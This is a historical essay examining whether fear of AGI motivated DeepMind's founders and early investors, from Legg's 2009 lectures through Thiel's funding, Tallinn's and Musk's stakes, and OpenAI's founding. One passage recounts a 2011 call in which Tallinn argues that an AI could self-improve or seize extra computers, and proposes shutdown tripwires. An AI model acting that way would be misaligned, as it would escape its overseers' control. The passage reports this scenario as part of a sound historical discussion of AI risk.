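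Hassabis mentioned the Manhattan Project while explaining why he liked his office, and the remark sounds more like pride in the size of the task than a statement about risk. He might also have meant that careful people must be the first to build AGI, since many of the project's scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Mallaby told the same audience that every early AI laboratory began with people saying that they must not destroy humanity. His evidence there about Hassabis was this recollection, which dates from years when everyone in the field was making such comparisons.

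### What Legg needed from a company

Legg had wanted to work on AGI for about a decade before he met Hassabis. While working as a software engineer, he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which forecast human-level AI within a few decades, and first made his own estimate of 2028. He told TIME in 2023 that he took this forecast seriously enough to go back to university.

After his doctorate he joined UCL's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, which studies the mathematics of learning in brains and machines. The interests he listed for Despres included "temporal difference learning", a method in which a program predicts how much reward is coming, compares that with its prediction a moment later, and uses the difference to correct itself. Neuroscientists had found that some of the brain's dopamine cells send a signal much like that correction. If brains and programs could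 learn in the same way, discoveries about the brain might help researchers design an AGI.

On 10 March 2010, a few months before DeepMind was founded, Legg argued at the University of Oxford that the brain's architecture offered useful design insights for AGI, according to the abstract in Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010). The abstract is entirely about design and doesn't warn about AGI's risks, although a warning would have been welcome at the school, which also housed the Future of Humanity Institute, whose researchers studied threats to human survival. Hassabis made a similar argument at the Singularity Summit five months later.

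UCL gave Legg the right ideas and colleagues, but it could not give him a large team with a single goal. *From academia to industry*, the abstract of a talk Legg gave after the sale to Google, describes the founders' vision as bringing together machine learning and neuroscience to create agents with general intelligence. Once they had investors, the founders hired specialists in neuroscience, deep learning, reinforcement learning and Bayesian statistics. To hire such a group at a university, Legg would first have had to win a permanent post and then apply for one grant after another, probably without using the term AGI, which most reviewers distrusted.

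Time mattered as well. Spending ten years building up an academic group would have used up more than half of the time Legg thought was left. He does not give this reason in the abstract, but it follows from his forecast, and it would have applied whether he wanted to make AGI safe or just to be the one who built it.

Hassabis had experience that Legg lacked in raising money and managing programmers, and he was ready to do both again. When he first looked for money for Elixir in the 1990s, a London financier gave him too much to drink at lunch and offered him a job as a currency trader, but Hassabis started the company anyway.

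### The lecture of 2009

Mallaby gives a more dramatic account in *The Infinity Machine*, where Hassabis and Legg first bond in 2009 at a lecture in which Legg warned that superintelligent machines could subjugate or annihilate people. If this is right, the danger of AGI was part of their friendship from the beginning, which makes it much more plausible that safety was a concern at DeepMind from its founding.

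Other accounts of their meeting are less dramatic. TIME reports only that they met in 2009 while Legg was a researcher at UCL. Live Forever Club's *Shane Legg*, a profile that reads like a company biography, says they met at the Gatsby Unit and that a shared curiosity about AI's "potential to positively impact society" later became the founding idea. These accounts are compatible with Mallaby's, since people can meet at work and become friends after a lecture. But the profile and Mallaby differ on what the two men had in common. A company biographer has reason to emphasize hope, while Mallaby, whose book compares Hassabis to Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, has reason to emphasize danger.

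Legg's best-documented talk that year was the one he gave on Halloween at Birkbeck College, a few minutes' walk from UCL. He wrote the abstract himself and listed seven topics in it. Five were about defining intelligence and the theory of learning machines, the sixth was whether people building an AI could learn anything useful from the brain, and only the seventh was whether anyone should build one.

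Wood, who chaired the meeting, wrote that the first 30 or so slides took about 100 minutes and dealt with learning algorithms. Another dozen covered subjects such as research on mice genetically engineered so that scientists could switch parts of the brain's reward system on and off. The danger came up only on the final slide, and Wood records no language about subjugation or annihilation. He does not mention Hassabis, but he names no one else in the audience either.

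If Hassabis was there, he heard far more about how to build AGI than about what it might do to people, and some of what he heard came from his own field. The date is also a problem, because Hodson has Hassabis trying to get into the Singularity Summit before the Birkbeck talk, yet Legg is supposed to have been his link to the people who ran the summit. Either Hassabis met them without Legg, or Hodson's dating is imprecise, or Hassabis and Legg were already close by October.

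A talk at the Gatsby Unit earlier in 2009 would fit the dates better. Legg worked there, and Hassabis could easily have attended. It would also fit the company biography, which places their meeting at the unit. But without an abstract or a listener's notes, nobody can check whether Legg warned his colleagues about annihilation or kept to the mathematics, as he did for most of the Birkbeck talk. The wording in Mallaby's story may come from the lecture, or from Legg's thesis and later interviews, which Hassabis would have known well by the time he spoke to Mallaby.

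Even if the lecture took place just as Mallaby describes it, Hassabis would have had two possible reasons to seek Legg out. He might have shared Legg's fear of AGI, or he might have been delighted to find another scientist who thought it was possible. Many people who think AGI is possible don't fear it. In 2009 very few researchers would discuss AGI at all, so believing it was possible was enough to make two people at the same university notice each other.

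Legg later used the subject in a similar way when hiring. He told TIME that he would talk to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it posed, to "see how they react to it". Many people found such talk "completely bonkers", and he wanted to know whether a candidate was comfortable thinking about things far beyond the current technology. An applicant could pass this test of open-mindedness without fearing AGI, and Hassabis could have passed it in 2009.

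According to the Millicosm reviewer, Hassabis turned to Legg because David Silver, the programmer he had recruited to Elixir, still felt burned by the experience. Silver had just finished a doctorate on reinforcement learning and was known for programs that played Go. If Silver was the first choice, Hassabis was looking for someone who could help him build AGI, and Legg's warnings were not what set him apart. The reviewer was summarizing a long book, though, and may have simplified the order of events.

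The anecdote is therefore better evidence of a shared belief that AGI was possible than of a shared worry about it. But if Hassabis heard Legg speak about extinction before asking him to co-found a company, he knew what Legg thought and was not put off by it, even if he didn't agree that the danger was urgent.

### Suleyman's different route

Suleyman grew up in Islington, the son of a Syrian taxi driver and an English nurse. At 19 he dropped out of a philosophy and theology degree at Oxford and helped set up the Muslim Youth Helpline, a telephone counselling service. He then worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London, Ken Livingstone, and co-founded Reos Partners, a consultancy that applied conflict-resolution methods to social problems. TIME describes him as a progressive activist and Hassabis's childhood friend.

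Suleyman, described as Hassabis's childhood friend, was born in 1984, eight years after Hassabis, and was the best friend of Hassabis's younger brother. Hodson writes that Hassabis, while still in school, told Suleyman that the world needed grand simulations to model its complexity and solve its hardest social problems. But Hassabis left school in 1992, when Suleyman was about eight, so the conversation more likely took place several years later, when only Suleyman was still at school.

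Whatever its date, the conversation helps explain why an activist would join an AI company. Suleyman had spent his twenties on problems that good intentions alone did not solve, such as conflicts in which every side had a reasonable case. A machine that could model a whole society might show which policies would work. Hassabis had tried to build a toy version of such a model in Republic, and an AGI would be a far more powerful one. AGI could therefore appeal to Suleyman as a tool for social reform, even if he had no interest in the nature of intelligence.

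According to Mallaby, Hassabis proposed the idea of DeepMind to Suleyman over a game of poker. Both men were keen players, and the setting suggests that Hassabis was recruiting someone he knew and trusted. Suleyman could not do the research, but he had started organisations and knew how to deal with officials, skills that Legg and most of the people they hoped to hire lacked.

Little evidence suggests that fear of extinction drew Suleyman in. The Millicosm reviewer says he "was never a believer" in a superintelligence that would transform life on Earth. That may overstate the case, because it is hard to help found an AGI company while thinking its goal is nonsense. But his whole career before 2010, which included a counselling service and a human rights post, had been about harm to living people, and nobody could have arranged that record afterwards to suit the company's image.

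Suleyman's later concern about AI is real, but it does not show what he wanted in 2010. The LessWrong reviewer of Mallaby's book thought better of him after reading it, because he had kept his attention on medium and large risks and had pushed harder than DeepMind's other leaders for outside oversight of its technology. In September 2026, as head of AI at Microsoft, he called on the top laboratories to coordinate on safety, which he said would mean telling third parties how capable their models were (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). After years of work on human rights and conflict resolution, he could have reached that position through an interest in holding power to account, without having shared Legg's fear of extinction when he joined.

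## The 2010 Singularity Summit and Peter Thiel's investment

By the summer of 2010 the founders had a plan, but almost nobody was willing to fund it. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, the podcaster Tim Ferriss read out a passage from Mallaby's book that described David Gammon, an eccentric financier who saw AGI as a search for "God's algorithm", as the closest Hassabis had come to a real investor. Mallaby told Ferriss that AI programs could not yet recognise a photograph of a cat, and that most people thought a company promising general intelligence was nuts. Hassabis needed an investor who already believed in AGI, and he went to San Francisco that August to find one.

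### The hosts and their funder

The Singularity Institute hosted the Summit, and Peter Thiel, who had co-founded PayPal and made the first outside investment in Facebook, funded it. According to *conversation among cade metz michael vassar jessica taylor*, a text on LessWrong, the institute owned the conference's name until 2012, when it sold the name to Singularity University, a separate organisation linked to the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

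The Institute also invited speakers who did not share its fears. In his October 2010 blog post *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Ben Goertzel, who spoke that year on AI and ageing, praised the Institute for inviting people who strongly disagreed with it. The "scary idea" was that anyone who built an advanced AGI without something close to a proof of its safety would very probably wipe out humanity. Goertzel accepted that AGI could be that dangerous in the worst case, but he saw no good argument that this was likely. He added that Kurzweil, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom knew the Institute's view well and did not accept it either.

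In 2008 the Institute had even joined Goertzel's company in providing the first money for OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI, though the relationship faded after Michael Vassar became the Institute's head. Speaking at the Summit or paying for it did not therefore mean that a person feared AGI.

Some of the Institute's followers were much less tolerant. When Goertzel wrote about OpenCog in the autumn of 2010, many of them commented that they hoped the project would fail before it killed everyone. Hassabis had announced the same goal of building AGI at the Institute's own summit two months earlier.

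### Hassabis's talk

Hassabis spoke on Saturday 14 August. Hodson writes that Hassabis was nervous and stalled in his first sentence, just before he said "AGI". The talk was titled "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI". According to Hodson's summary, most of it explained why the two usual approaches would fail and what should replace them.

One approach was symbolic AI, in which researchers try to write down all the rules a thinking machine would need. It had been popular in the 1980s and 1990s but had disappointed. Hassabis, who had written such rules for his own game characters, argued that the mind's organisation is too subtle for anyone to describe that way.

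The other approach was to copy the brain's physical networks inside a computer. Hassabis thought this was far too big a job, comparable to mapping every star in the universe, and that it looked at the wrong level of the brain. Someone who wanted to know how Microsoft Excel works would learn little by watching the computer's transistors. Two days before the talk, he said in an interview for The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010) that projects such as Blue Brain, a Swiss attempt to simulate brain tissue in detail, were "at least 50 years away" from AGI. Other speakers at the Summit debated whether anyone would soon emulate biological systems realistically.

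He proposed working between these two levels and looking for the brain's algorithms, the procedures it uses to solve problems. Researchers would first use brain scans and recordings from single cells to find out how the brain performs a task. They would then write a program that follows the same procedure, without imitating the cells that carry it out. The program might look quite different from the brain, because silicon does not have the limitations of living tissue.

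Hassabis gave The Kurzweil Library an example of a problem he hoped to solve this way. Programs could learn to pick out patterns in an image, but there was no good way to get from those patterns to abstract knowledge, such as what a city is or how heavy an object is. People do this routinely, so the brain must have a method. In the talk, he pointed to studies suggesting that the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general principles from them. An AI could similarly store its experiences and replay them. Hodson notes that the learning programs DeepMind later built did replay their experiences.

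Legg had forecast this kind of project on his Halloween slide ten months earlier, and Hassabis was now proposing to lead one.

### Danger in the founders' talks

Hodson reports no warning about AGI in the talk. He was probably working from the recording, since he describes Hassabis's jumper, his pacing and the logo on his opening slide. If Hassabis had said that AGI might kill people, Hodson would have had good reason to quote it, because his article is about who should control a possibly dangerous technology. The interview two days earlier doesn't mention danger either. Both could have left out a passing remark, but danger was clearly not one of Hassabis's main points.

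Legg also gave a talk, listed as "Universal measures of intelligence" in *some singularity summit 2010 videos now up*, a list of recordings posted on LessWrong soon afterwards. That was the subject of his thesis, where his measure dealt only with ability. He also joined Yudkowsky, Goertzel and the psychologist John Tooby on a panel about narrow and general intelligence, where the danger from AGI may well have come up. The list gives only titles, which don't show whether the speakers discussed that danger. Even Yudkowsky's talk had a cheerful title, "Simplified Humanism and Positive Futurism".

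Legg was willing to talk about AGI risk in public. Mallaby told Ferriss that a grainy online video shows the 2009 lecture that, in Mallaby's view, led to DeepMind's founding. Near the end, Legg turns from the progress of algorithms and computers to the threat that machines might escape human control, and he smiles as he says it. When someone in the audience objects that he has offered no remedy, Legg repeats the question, "How do we stop it?", and almost giggles. The video records the warning, but the connection between the lecture and the company still rests on memory. Mallaby thinks Legg laughed because annihilation is too absurd to contemplate with a straight face. People also often laugh when they have no answer, and Legg had said in print that he didn't have one.

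Hassabis did not raise AGI risk in his Summit talk, although the hosts had built an organisation around the danger and the audience would have taken it seriously. This makes the omission more significant than it would have been in a talk to ordinary scientists. If fear of AGI had been his main reason for starting a company, he could easily have said so there. The omission also counts against the view that he used talk of safety to attract money, since this was an ideal audience for it. His talk best fits the view that he was mainly interested in the science, though a short technical lecture is limited evidence of what he thought.

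### A minute with Thiel

Hodson calls the lecture "an alibi". He writes that Hassabis needed one minute with Thiel and had spent a year trying to get invited. Business Insider, retelling a report in The New York Times, quotes Hassabis as saying that he worked on the approach for a year and chose chess as his "unique hook" because he knew Thiel loved the game.

Hassabis and Thiel met at a party at Thiel's home. According to the usual account, Hassabis didn't mention AGI at first and talked about the bishop and the knight in chess. The two pieces are considered equal in value but move in completely different ways, and the best players understand what each can do that the other can't. Thiel was impressed enough to meet Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman the next day. DeepMind tells much the same story, and in the notes to an episode of its own podcast it promises to explain how Hassabis's love of chess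 helped him get start-up funding (DeepMind, 2019).

Nobody has reported in any detail what the founders told Thiel at that second meeting, where they had to explain what the company was for. Hassabis has described in general terms the pitch he made to investors that year. He told an audience at Stanford that step one was to solve intelligence and step two was to use it to solve everything else, and that people were "quite confused" (McDowell, 2026). He was speaking sixteen years later, while promoting AI as a tool for science. Still, an investor who heard only those two steps would not have learned that AGI might be dangerous.

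Hodson writes that Hassabis has never explained why he wanted Thiel in particular. Thiel was rich, had already paid for several of these conferences and took AGI seriously, which hardly any other investor did. These reasons are probably enough to explain the choice. Thiel's links with Yudkowsky might have attracted a founder who wanted a backer concerned about safety, or one who just wanted a backer who would not dismiss AGI.

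### What Thiel's money bought

Accounts of the first round of funding differ on who invested and how much.

| Source | Investor | Amount | In dollars, at about $1.60 to the pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodson | All investors | £2 million | $3.2 million |
| Hodson | Thiel | £1.4 million | $2.24 million |
| Business Insider | Thiel | $2.25 million | $2.25 million |
| Mallaby, speaking to Ferriss | Founders Fund, Thiel's firm | $2 million | $2 million |

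Hodson's and Business Insider's figures agree when converted to the same currency, and Mallaby's $2 million looks like the same sum rounded down. Hodson and Business Insider name Thiel as the investor, but Mallaby names Founders Fund, the venture capital firm Thiel set up after PayPal. The company register supports Mallaby, since it was Luke Nosek, a partner in the firm, who joined DeepMind's board in February 2011. DeepMind issued shares two days later, so Founders Fund may not have paid until six months after the party.

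The size of the firm's stake in DeepMind is less clear. Mallaby says the firm invested at a valuation of $4 million and so got half the company. That is correct if the $4 million includes the new money, but this reading is hard to reconcile with Hodson's total. Investors who put in $3.2 million would have owned 80% of DeepMind, leaving the founders with 20% before they had properly started. If the company was worth $4 million before the investment, it was worth $7.2 million afterwards. Thiel's $2.24 million would then have bought about 31%, and the founders and any other existing shareholders would have kept 56%.

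Hodson also reports that Thiel and the other early investors made a 5,000% return when Google bought the company for $600 million. On £1.4 million, that comes to about £71 million, or close to $120 million at the early 2014 exchange rate, which is roughly a fifth of the purchase price. Later investors would have reduced the firm's original share, and a fall from 31% to 20% is more plausible than a fall from 50% to 20%. But all these figures are round, and Mallaby may know of terms that Hodson did not.

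On either reading, Founders Fund held a large enough share to ask for almost anything. It could have made its investment conditional on DeepMind employing a safety researcher or promising not to build certain systems. Hodson mentions no such condition, and neither does Mallaby in describing the deal to Ferriss. The investors did ask about location. Hassabis refused to move to California, and Thiel and his partners reacted as though London were impossibly remote. Hassabis was prepared to risk his only serious offer to stay there. By Hodson's account, he has always tried to protect the company's independence, and distance from Silicon Valley helped with that.

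### Why Thiel and Nosek invested

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Thiel told the audience that his greatest fear about the future was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, not that robots would rise up. He thought the world needed new technology to hold off economic decline. Hodson adds that Thiel believed in AGI even more fervently than Hassabis did.

This is the best available evidence of Thiel's motives, because he said it a year before he met Hassabis and had no investment in the company to justify. The audience also included the people most worried about AGI, so he had little reason to play the danger down. An investor who thinks AGI is urgently needed and overdue will naturally fund a company that hopes to build it sooner. But Thiel was ranking his fears, so he may still have worried somewhat about the dangers of AGI even though stagnation worried him most.

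Thiel's later remarks about DeepMind are mostly about Hassabis. He told Mallaby that "missionary" entrepreneurs tend to have one company inside them, and that Hassabis's was to build AGI. Mallaby told Ferriss that Hassabis would have been happy to do this at a university, and founded a company only because a university would not work. Investors like missionaries because they don't give up when things go badly. Thiel was complimenting Hassabis's determination, and the compliment would apply equally well to someone who had never thought about safety.

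Thiel also liked DeepMind because almost nobody else did. He held that venture capitalists make nearly all their profits from a few improbable bets, so a firm that invests only in what everyone approves of will do badly. *Book Review* on LessWrong, which draws on Mallaby, reports that he was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was a contrarian choice, and that by late 2012 he had decided against investing more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre description of AGI in 2012. It is an even odder reason for someone who had invested out of fear. As AGI came closer and more companies took an interest, a worried shareholder would have had more cause to hold on to his influence over one of them. (Mallaby told Ferriss that the firm did put money into a later round after it refused to lead it, so "abandoned" may be too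 strong.)

Nosek, rather than Thiel, pushed the deal through. Mallaby describes Thiel as interested but aloof, and Nosek as the enthusiast who "falls in love" with founders. Nosek had been at PayPal with Thiel and had persuaded Founders Fund to back Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. In 2010 he was looking for the next Musk. When the other partners objected to London, he offered to fly there for the board meetings himself. Thiel had set up the firm so that a partner with a strong conviction could go ahead without winning a vote, so Nosek could proceed despite his colleagues' doubts.

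Nosek's reasons therefore matter at least as much as Thiel's. In Mallaby's account, they were about Hassabis: his chess, his five wins at an all-round games championship, the way he talked, and an obsession with powerful AI that went back to his teens. Mallaby doesn't mention fear of AGI among them. He was telling Ferriss, who knew Nosek, what makes a good investor, so he had reason to dwell on enthusiasm and leave other things out. Still, he would probably have mentioned the danger of AI if it had been decisive, since he and Ferriss discussed that danger at length elsewhere in the conversation.

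The best argument on the other side is that Thiel also gave money to Yudkowsky's circle, whose purpose was to prevent a catastrophe. But he could have done that because he found its members interesting, or because they were among the few people who thought hard about a future he wanted to hasten. He may also have come to regret the gifts. *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), a post on the blog New Savanna, interprets part of a talk Thiel gave at the Oxford Union that way, though the blogger calls the interpretation speculative and somewhat polemical. The talk was about technological stagnation, the same worry Thiel had described in 2009. The post's interpretation concerns his gifts to Yudkowsky, not his investment in DeepMind.

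### Yudkowsky's introduction and Altman's remark

*Book Review* on Millicosm gives the most specific account of how the founders reached Thiel. In its summary of Mallaby, Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel. Legg was a natural link between Hassabis and the people who ran the conference, because he had praised the Institute in his thesis and won a prize that carried its name.

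Other accounts give Yudkowsky a smaller role. LittleSis, a website that records connections between powerful people, describes him as the host of the conference where Hassabis met Thiel and won his backing, but does not say that he introduced them. Neither Hodson's account of the approach to Thiel nor Business Insider's version of the chess story mentions him. These accounts can all be true, since Yudkowsky could have introduced the two men briefly and left Hassabis to start the conversation.

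In the best-known statement of Yudkowsky's importance, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. As one example, he said Yudkowsky had "helped deepmind get funded" when AGI was far outside respectable opinion. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

Altman was running another start-up in 2010 and had no known part in DeepMind's first round, so he was presumably repeating what he had heard. He knew Thiel well, so he probably heard it from someone who was there. He also had a reason to enjoy saying it, because Yudkowsky was by then the most prominent critic of companies like OpenAI, and Altman was telling him that he had helped create them. The remark is also vague, and could refer to the introduction, the Summit, or years of essays that had persuaded people to take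 AGI seriously.

None of the accounts of the introduction quotes Yudkowsky on what he did at the Summit or why. People who follow his work say he has admitted that his efforts helped bring both DeepMind and OpenAI into existence and made the situation much worse by his own standards. But when one of them repeated this in an online discussion, another only vaguely remembered him saying anything like it. His motive matters because the Institute's position implied that nobody should attempt AGI before solving the problem of friendliness. He may have thought that a project with Legg in it was safer than the alternatives, or he may just have been polite to a speaker who wanted to meet the sponsor.

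Yudkowsky's introduction probably made little difference. Hassabis and Legg were both speakers at a conference that Thiel paid for, and Hassabis had been preparing for a year to catch Thiel's attention. If Yudkowsky had not been there, someone else could have pointed Thiel out.

The conference would have been much harder to replace. Hassabis had no network in California and was asking for money to pursue a goal that most investors considered ridiculous. The Institute had created an event where that goal was respectable, and had attracted a billionaire who already believed in it. In this sense, people worried about AGI made DeepMind's first funding possible, even though Thiel and Nosek seem to have invested for other reasons. An investor could accept the Institute's claim that AGI was coming and ignore its warning, and a fund looking for improbable bets with enormous potential returns had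 a strong incentive to do so.

How much the Institute's help mattered depends on what Hassabis would have done without it. He might have gone back to Gammon, or found a backer in London who knew nothing about the Singularity. He had raised money for a games studio in the 1990s, when he had accomplished less, and he was by every account extremely persuasive. But he evidently did not think his other prospects were good, because he spent a year trying to get one minute with Thiel.

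## Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk as investors worried about AI

Thiel and Nosek apparently backed DeepMind without much fear of AGI. Two later investors, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, gave that fear as their reason for investing. Both invested after DeepMind was founded, so their motives can't explain why it exists, but their investments give some idea of what Hassabis was saying about AGI in those years and how much a worried shareholder could do.

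### How Tallinn came to fear AGI

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, helped build the internet telephone service Skype and sold his shares when eBay bought it in 2005. He told Edge in about 2015 that he was looking for other important things to do when he came across Yudkowsky's essays. There were so many that he wrote software to put them in order. He recalled on the podcast Manifold in April 2026 that he emailed Yudkowsky after deciding that Yudkowsky could write faster than he could read. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), Tallinn was a sceptic until the two men talked for four hours at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009.

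Tallinn was almost certainly worried about AI before he invested in DeepMind, although a profile in Fortune (2020) traces his worry to the investment. On 10 May 2011, seven months before he joined DeepMind's board, he discussed AGI risk by telephone with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains an edited transcript of the call and the emails that followed. Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits. He compared his attitude to that of someone with a terminal disease, who will try a treatment even if it may have come too early.

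Karnofsky wanted to know whether the Singularity Institute deserved donations. Tallinn admitted that he knew little about its research. He thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI, which many of the AI developers he met had not considered. He also wanted it to build practical tools, such as "tripwires" that would shut down an AGI if it behaved unexpectedly.

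Karnofsky doubted that the Institute's work would ever matter. He expected an AGI to resemble Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. People could read the machine's advice and decide whether to follow it. Tallinn replied that someone could easily attach a simple program that repeatedly queried the AGI for the best action and carried it out. The developers would also be tempted to ask the machine how to improve its own code. Even calculating an answer might be dangerous, because the machine might take over more computers to solve a very hard problem.

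Tallinn thought Karnofsky's argument held only if the first AGI was of this advisory kind, its calculations were harmless, and nobody could use it to build a more dangerous kind. Three independent conditions that are each 50% likely will all hold only 12.5% of the time. Tallinn thought the combination was less than 10% likely, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky accepted the three conditions as a rough summary of his position but still disagreed about the odds.

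Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and raised a different objection. Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei said the bomb might look nothing like what they imagined, and that the actions they associated with defusing it might set it off. This objection applies at least as much to investing in an AGI company as to funding the Institute.

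Some of Tallinn's remarks in the exchange fit DeepMind well, though he did not name it. He expected important discoveries from "neuroscientists and AGI startups", and thought the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, "be they commercial or not". He knew of between two and five such groups, and may already have been counting DeepMind among them, since he has said he met Hassabis in about 2011. Either way, he had a reason to invest in an AGI company before the end of that year, because he believed it mattered whether the people who built AGI were aware of the danger.

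### Investing to displace other money

Tallinn's investment fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, worth roughly $6 million at the reported sale price of $600 million to $650 million. Thiel's firm held perhaps a fifth of the company. Writers often list Tallinn with Thiel as one of DeepMind's original funders, but Tallinn has corrected this, saying he took no part in the first round.

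Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that his strategy was "to displace money that doesn't care". In 2024 he told Manifold that he also wanted a voice in the companies, and that he stayed a small investor to avoid accelerating them.

The first part of the argument works only if the company has more offers than it needs. Suppose a company wants $10 million and investors have offered $15 million. If Tallinn puts in $1 million, somebody else puts in $1 million less, and the research goes no faster. But if the company can find only $9 million elsewhere, his money pays for a tenth of its research. DeepMind was much closer to the second case in 2010. By late 2012 Thiel considered it too expensive, which suggests that other money was available. Tallinn's argument therefore fits the rounds he joined better than the one he missed, though at the end of 2011 DeepMind may still have needed every investor it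 could get.

Tallinn's investment in DeepMind fits his rule about staying small better than some of his later investments do. According to Semafor, he led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million and worried at the time that he was helping to create another competitor.

With a 1% stake, Tallinn couldn't outvote anyone at DeepMind, so any influence he had came from his board seat, where he could see what the company was doing and argue with the founders. He hasn't claimed to have changed any particular decision there. In 2026, he said of AI companies in general that if one doesn't want to do something, "I don't think I can make them to do a thing." In 2023, he told Semafor that "Plan A failed", because laboratories he had funded would not sign a public letter calling for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI research.

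AI companies may also have influenced Tallinn. He told Edge that he had become much calmer about AI, perhaps because he had spent so long around AI companies and knew their people meant well. An investor who joins a company to keep watch on it also makes friends there and stands to profit if it succeeds, and either could make him less watchful, though Tallinn may simply have learned that these people were careful. In the same interview, he said that people who fund a technology share responsibility for how it turns out, so he did not think his good intentions excused him.

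### Musk's investment and Hassabis's warning

Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla as well as SpaceX, met Hassabis through Thiel's firm. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk dates the meeting to 2012 and puts Musk's investment at $5 million. In Isaacson's account, Musk said he wanted people to settle on Mars in case a catastrophe destroyed civilisation on Earth, and Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of catastrophes. Musk said nothing for almost a minute. He decided Hassabis might be right and invested so that he could monitor DeepMind's work. This seems to be the conversation in which, according to Mallaby, Hassabis said an AI could follow people to Mars.

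Musk described his motive in similar terms in June 2014, when he told CNBC that he had invested to keep an eye on AI and not to make a return. He was rich and had already sold his shares to Google, so it was easy for him to say he didn't care about the profit. But his later behaviour supports his account. He spent years and considerable money trying to limit DeepMind's power, which an investor interested only in the return would have had no reason to do.

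### What an investor's fear shows about the founders

Tallinn learned to fear AGI from Yudkowsky, so his fear is weak evidence about what Hassabis believed. Few rich people in 2011 took AGI seriously, and many who did had come across the idea through the Singularity Institute. If half of the people willing to fund an AGI company feared AGI, a founder who picked four of them at random would have a 15 in 16 chance of getting at least one who feared it, even if he had never thought about safety himself. DeepMind's founders also took money from Thiel, who worried more about stagnation, so they did not require investors to fear AGI.

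Musk's investment reveals more, because in his case the founder warned the investor. If Isaacson and Mallaby are right, Hassabis raised the danger himself and described it well enough to alarm a man who had already thought a good deal about catastrophes. So by 2012 Hassabis understood the argument for AGI risk and was willing to make it in private.

Hassabis probably also chose the subject to suit Musk, as he had tailored his approach to Thiel, though he may well have believed what he said. Musk had just told him that he built rockets to save humanity, so a danger that people could not escape by rocket was likely to interest him in an AI company. It would have been a terrible pitch to an ordinary investor, who does not expect to hear that a company's product may kill people.

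Tallinn sees the same ambiguity among the leaders of AI companies today. He told Manifold that some talk about extinction because they believe it could happen, but that doing so also makes a leader more credible to talented staff who worry about it. He is fairly sure that many are sincere. Appealing to staff was probably a weaker motive at DeepMind in its first years, since Legg found that many job applicants thought the subject was mad. Talk of AGI risk was more useful then for raising money from a few rich people than for hiring.

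### Musk's attempt to stop the sale

At the end of 2013 Musk learned that Google, led by his friend Larry Page, was planning to buy DeepMind. He tried to bring the company into Tesla or SpaceX instead. Isaacson writes that Musk and Nosek tried to raise the money for a rival deal and spoke to Hassabis for an hour from a closet at a party in Los Angeles. Musk told him that Page should not control the future of AI, but Hassabis sold to Google.

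Musk explained why he distrusted Page in court on 28 April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its original purpose. He told the jury that AI "could kill us all" and said OpenAI exists because of an argument in which Page called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly prefers his own species (Fortune, 2026). This is Musk's own account of a private argument, given in a case he had brought. The jury rejected his suit in May (Tabios, 2026).

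Musk's plan would have moved the technology from one billionaire's company to another's. Even if he was right about Page, this would have made DeepMind safer only if Musk was a better person to control it. The failed attempt also shows a weakness in investing in a company to keep watch on it. Musk could not use his shares to prevent a sale that the founders and other shareholders wanted, and once Google owned DeepMind, he was no longer a shareholder. He still had some access through people he knew, and DeepMind's ethics board met at SpaceX in 2015, but by the end of that year he was backing a competitor.

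### OpenAI and the "AGI dictatorship"

Musk founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others in December 2015. Altman had argued for a rival to Google in an email to Musk that May, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The same reasoning could have justified founding DeepMind in 2010, but by 2015 Altman was using it to argue for getting ahead of Google, which owned DeepMind.

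Much of Musk's suspicion centred on Hassabis. *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head*, a Verge article reposted by Digitpatrox, describes evidence from the 2026 trial. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis, and recalled that Musk's first question at a dinner about AI was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

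The best-known accusation is that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". The phrase comes from an email to Musk signed by OpenAI co-founders Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, its leading scientist, on 20 September 2017, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* misattributes the words to Musk. Brockman and Sutskever wrote: "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship." They said they shared this concern, so it would be a bad idea to set up OpenAI in a way that would let Musk become a dictator himself.

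The email is good evidence of what Musk believed in 2017, because Brockman and Sutskever were reminding him of his own view to win an argument. It is poor evidence about Hassabis, since none of the three worked at DeepMind and all of them were competing with it. The accusation also concerns who would control a successful AGI, so even if it was fair, Hassabis could still have sincerely feared an AGI that nobody controlled.

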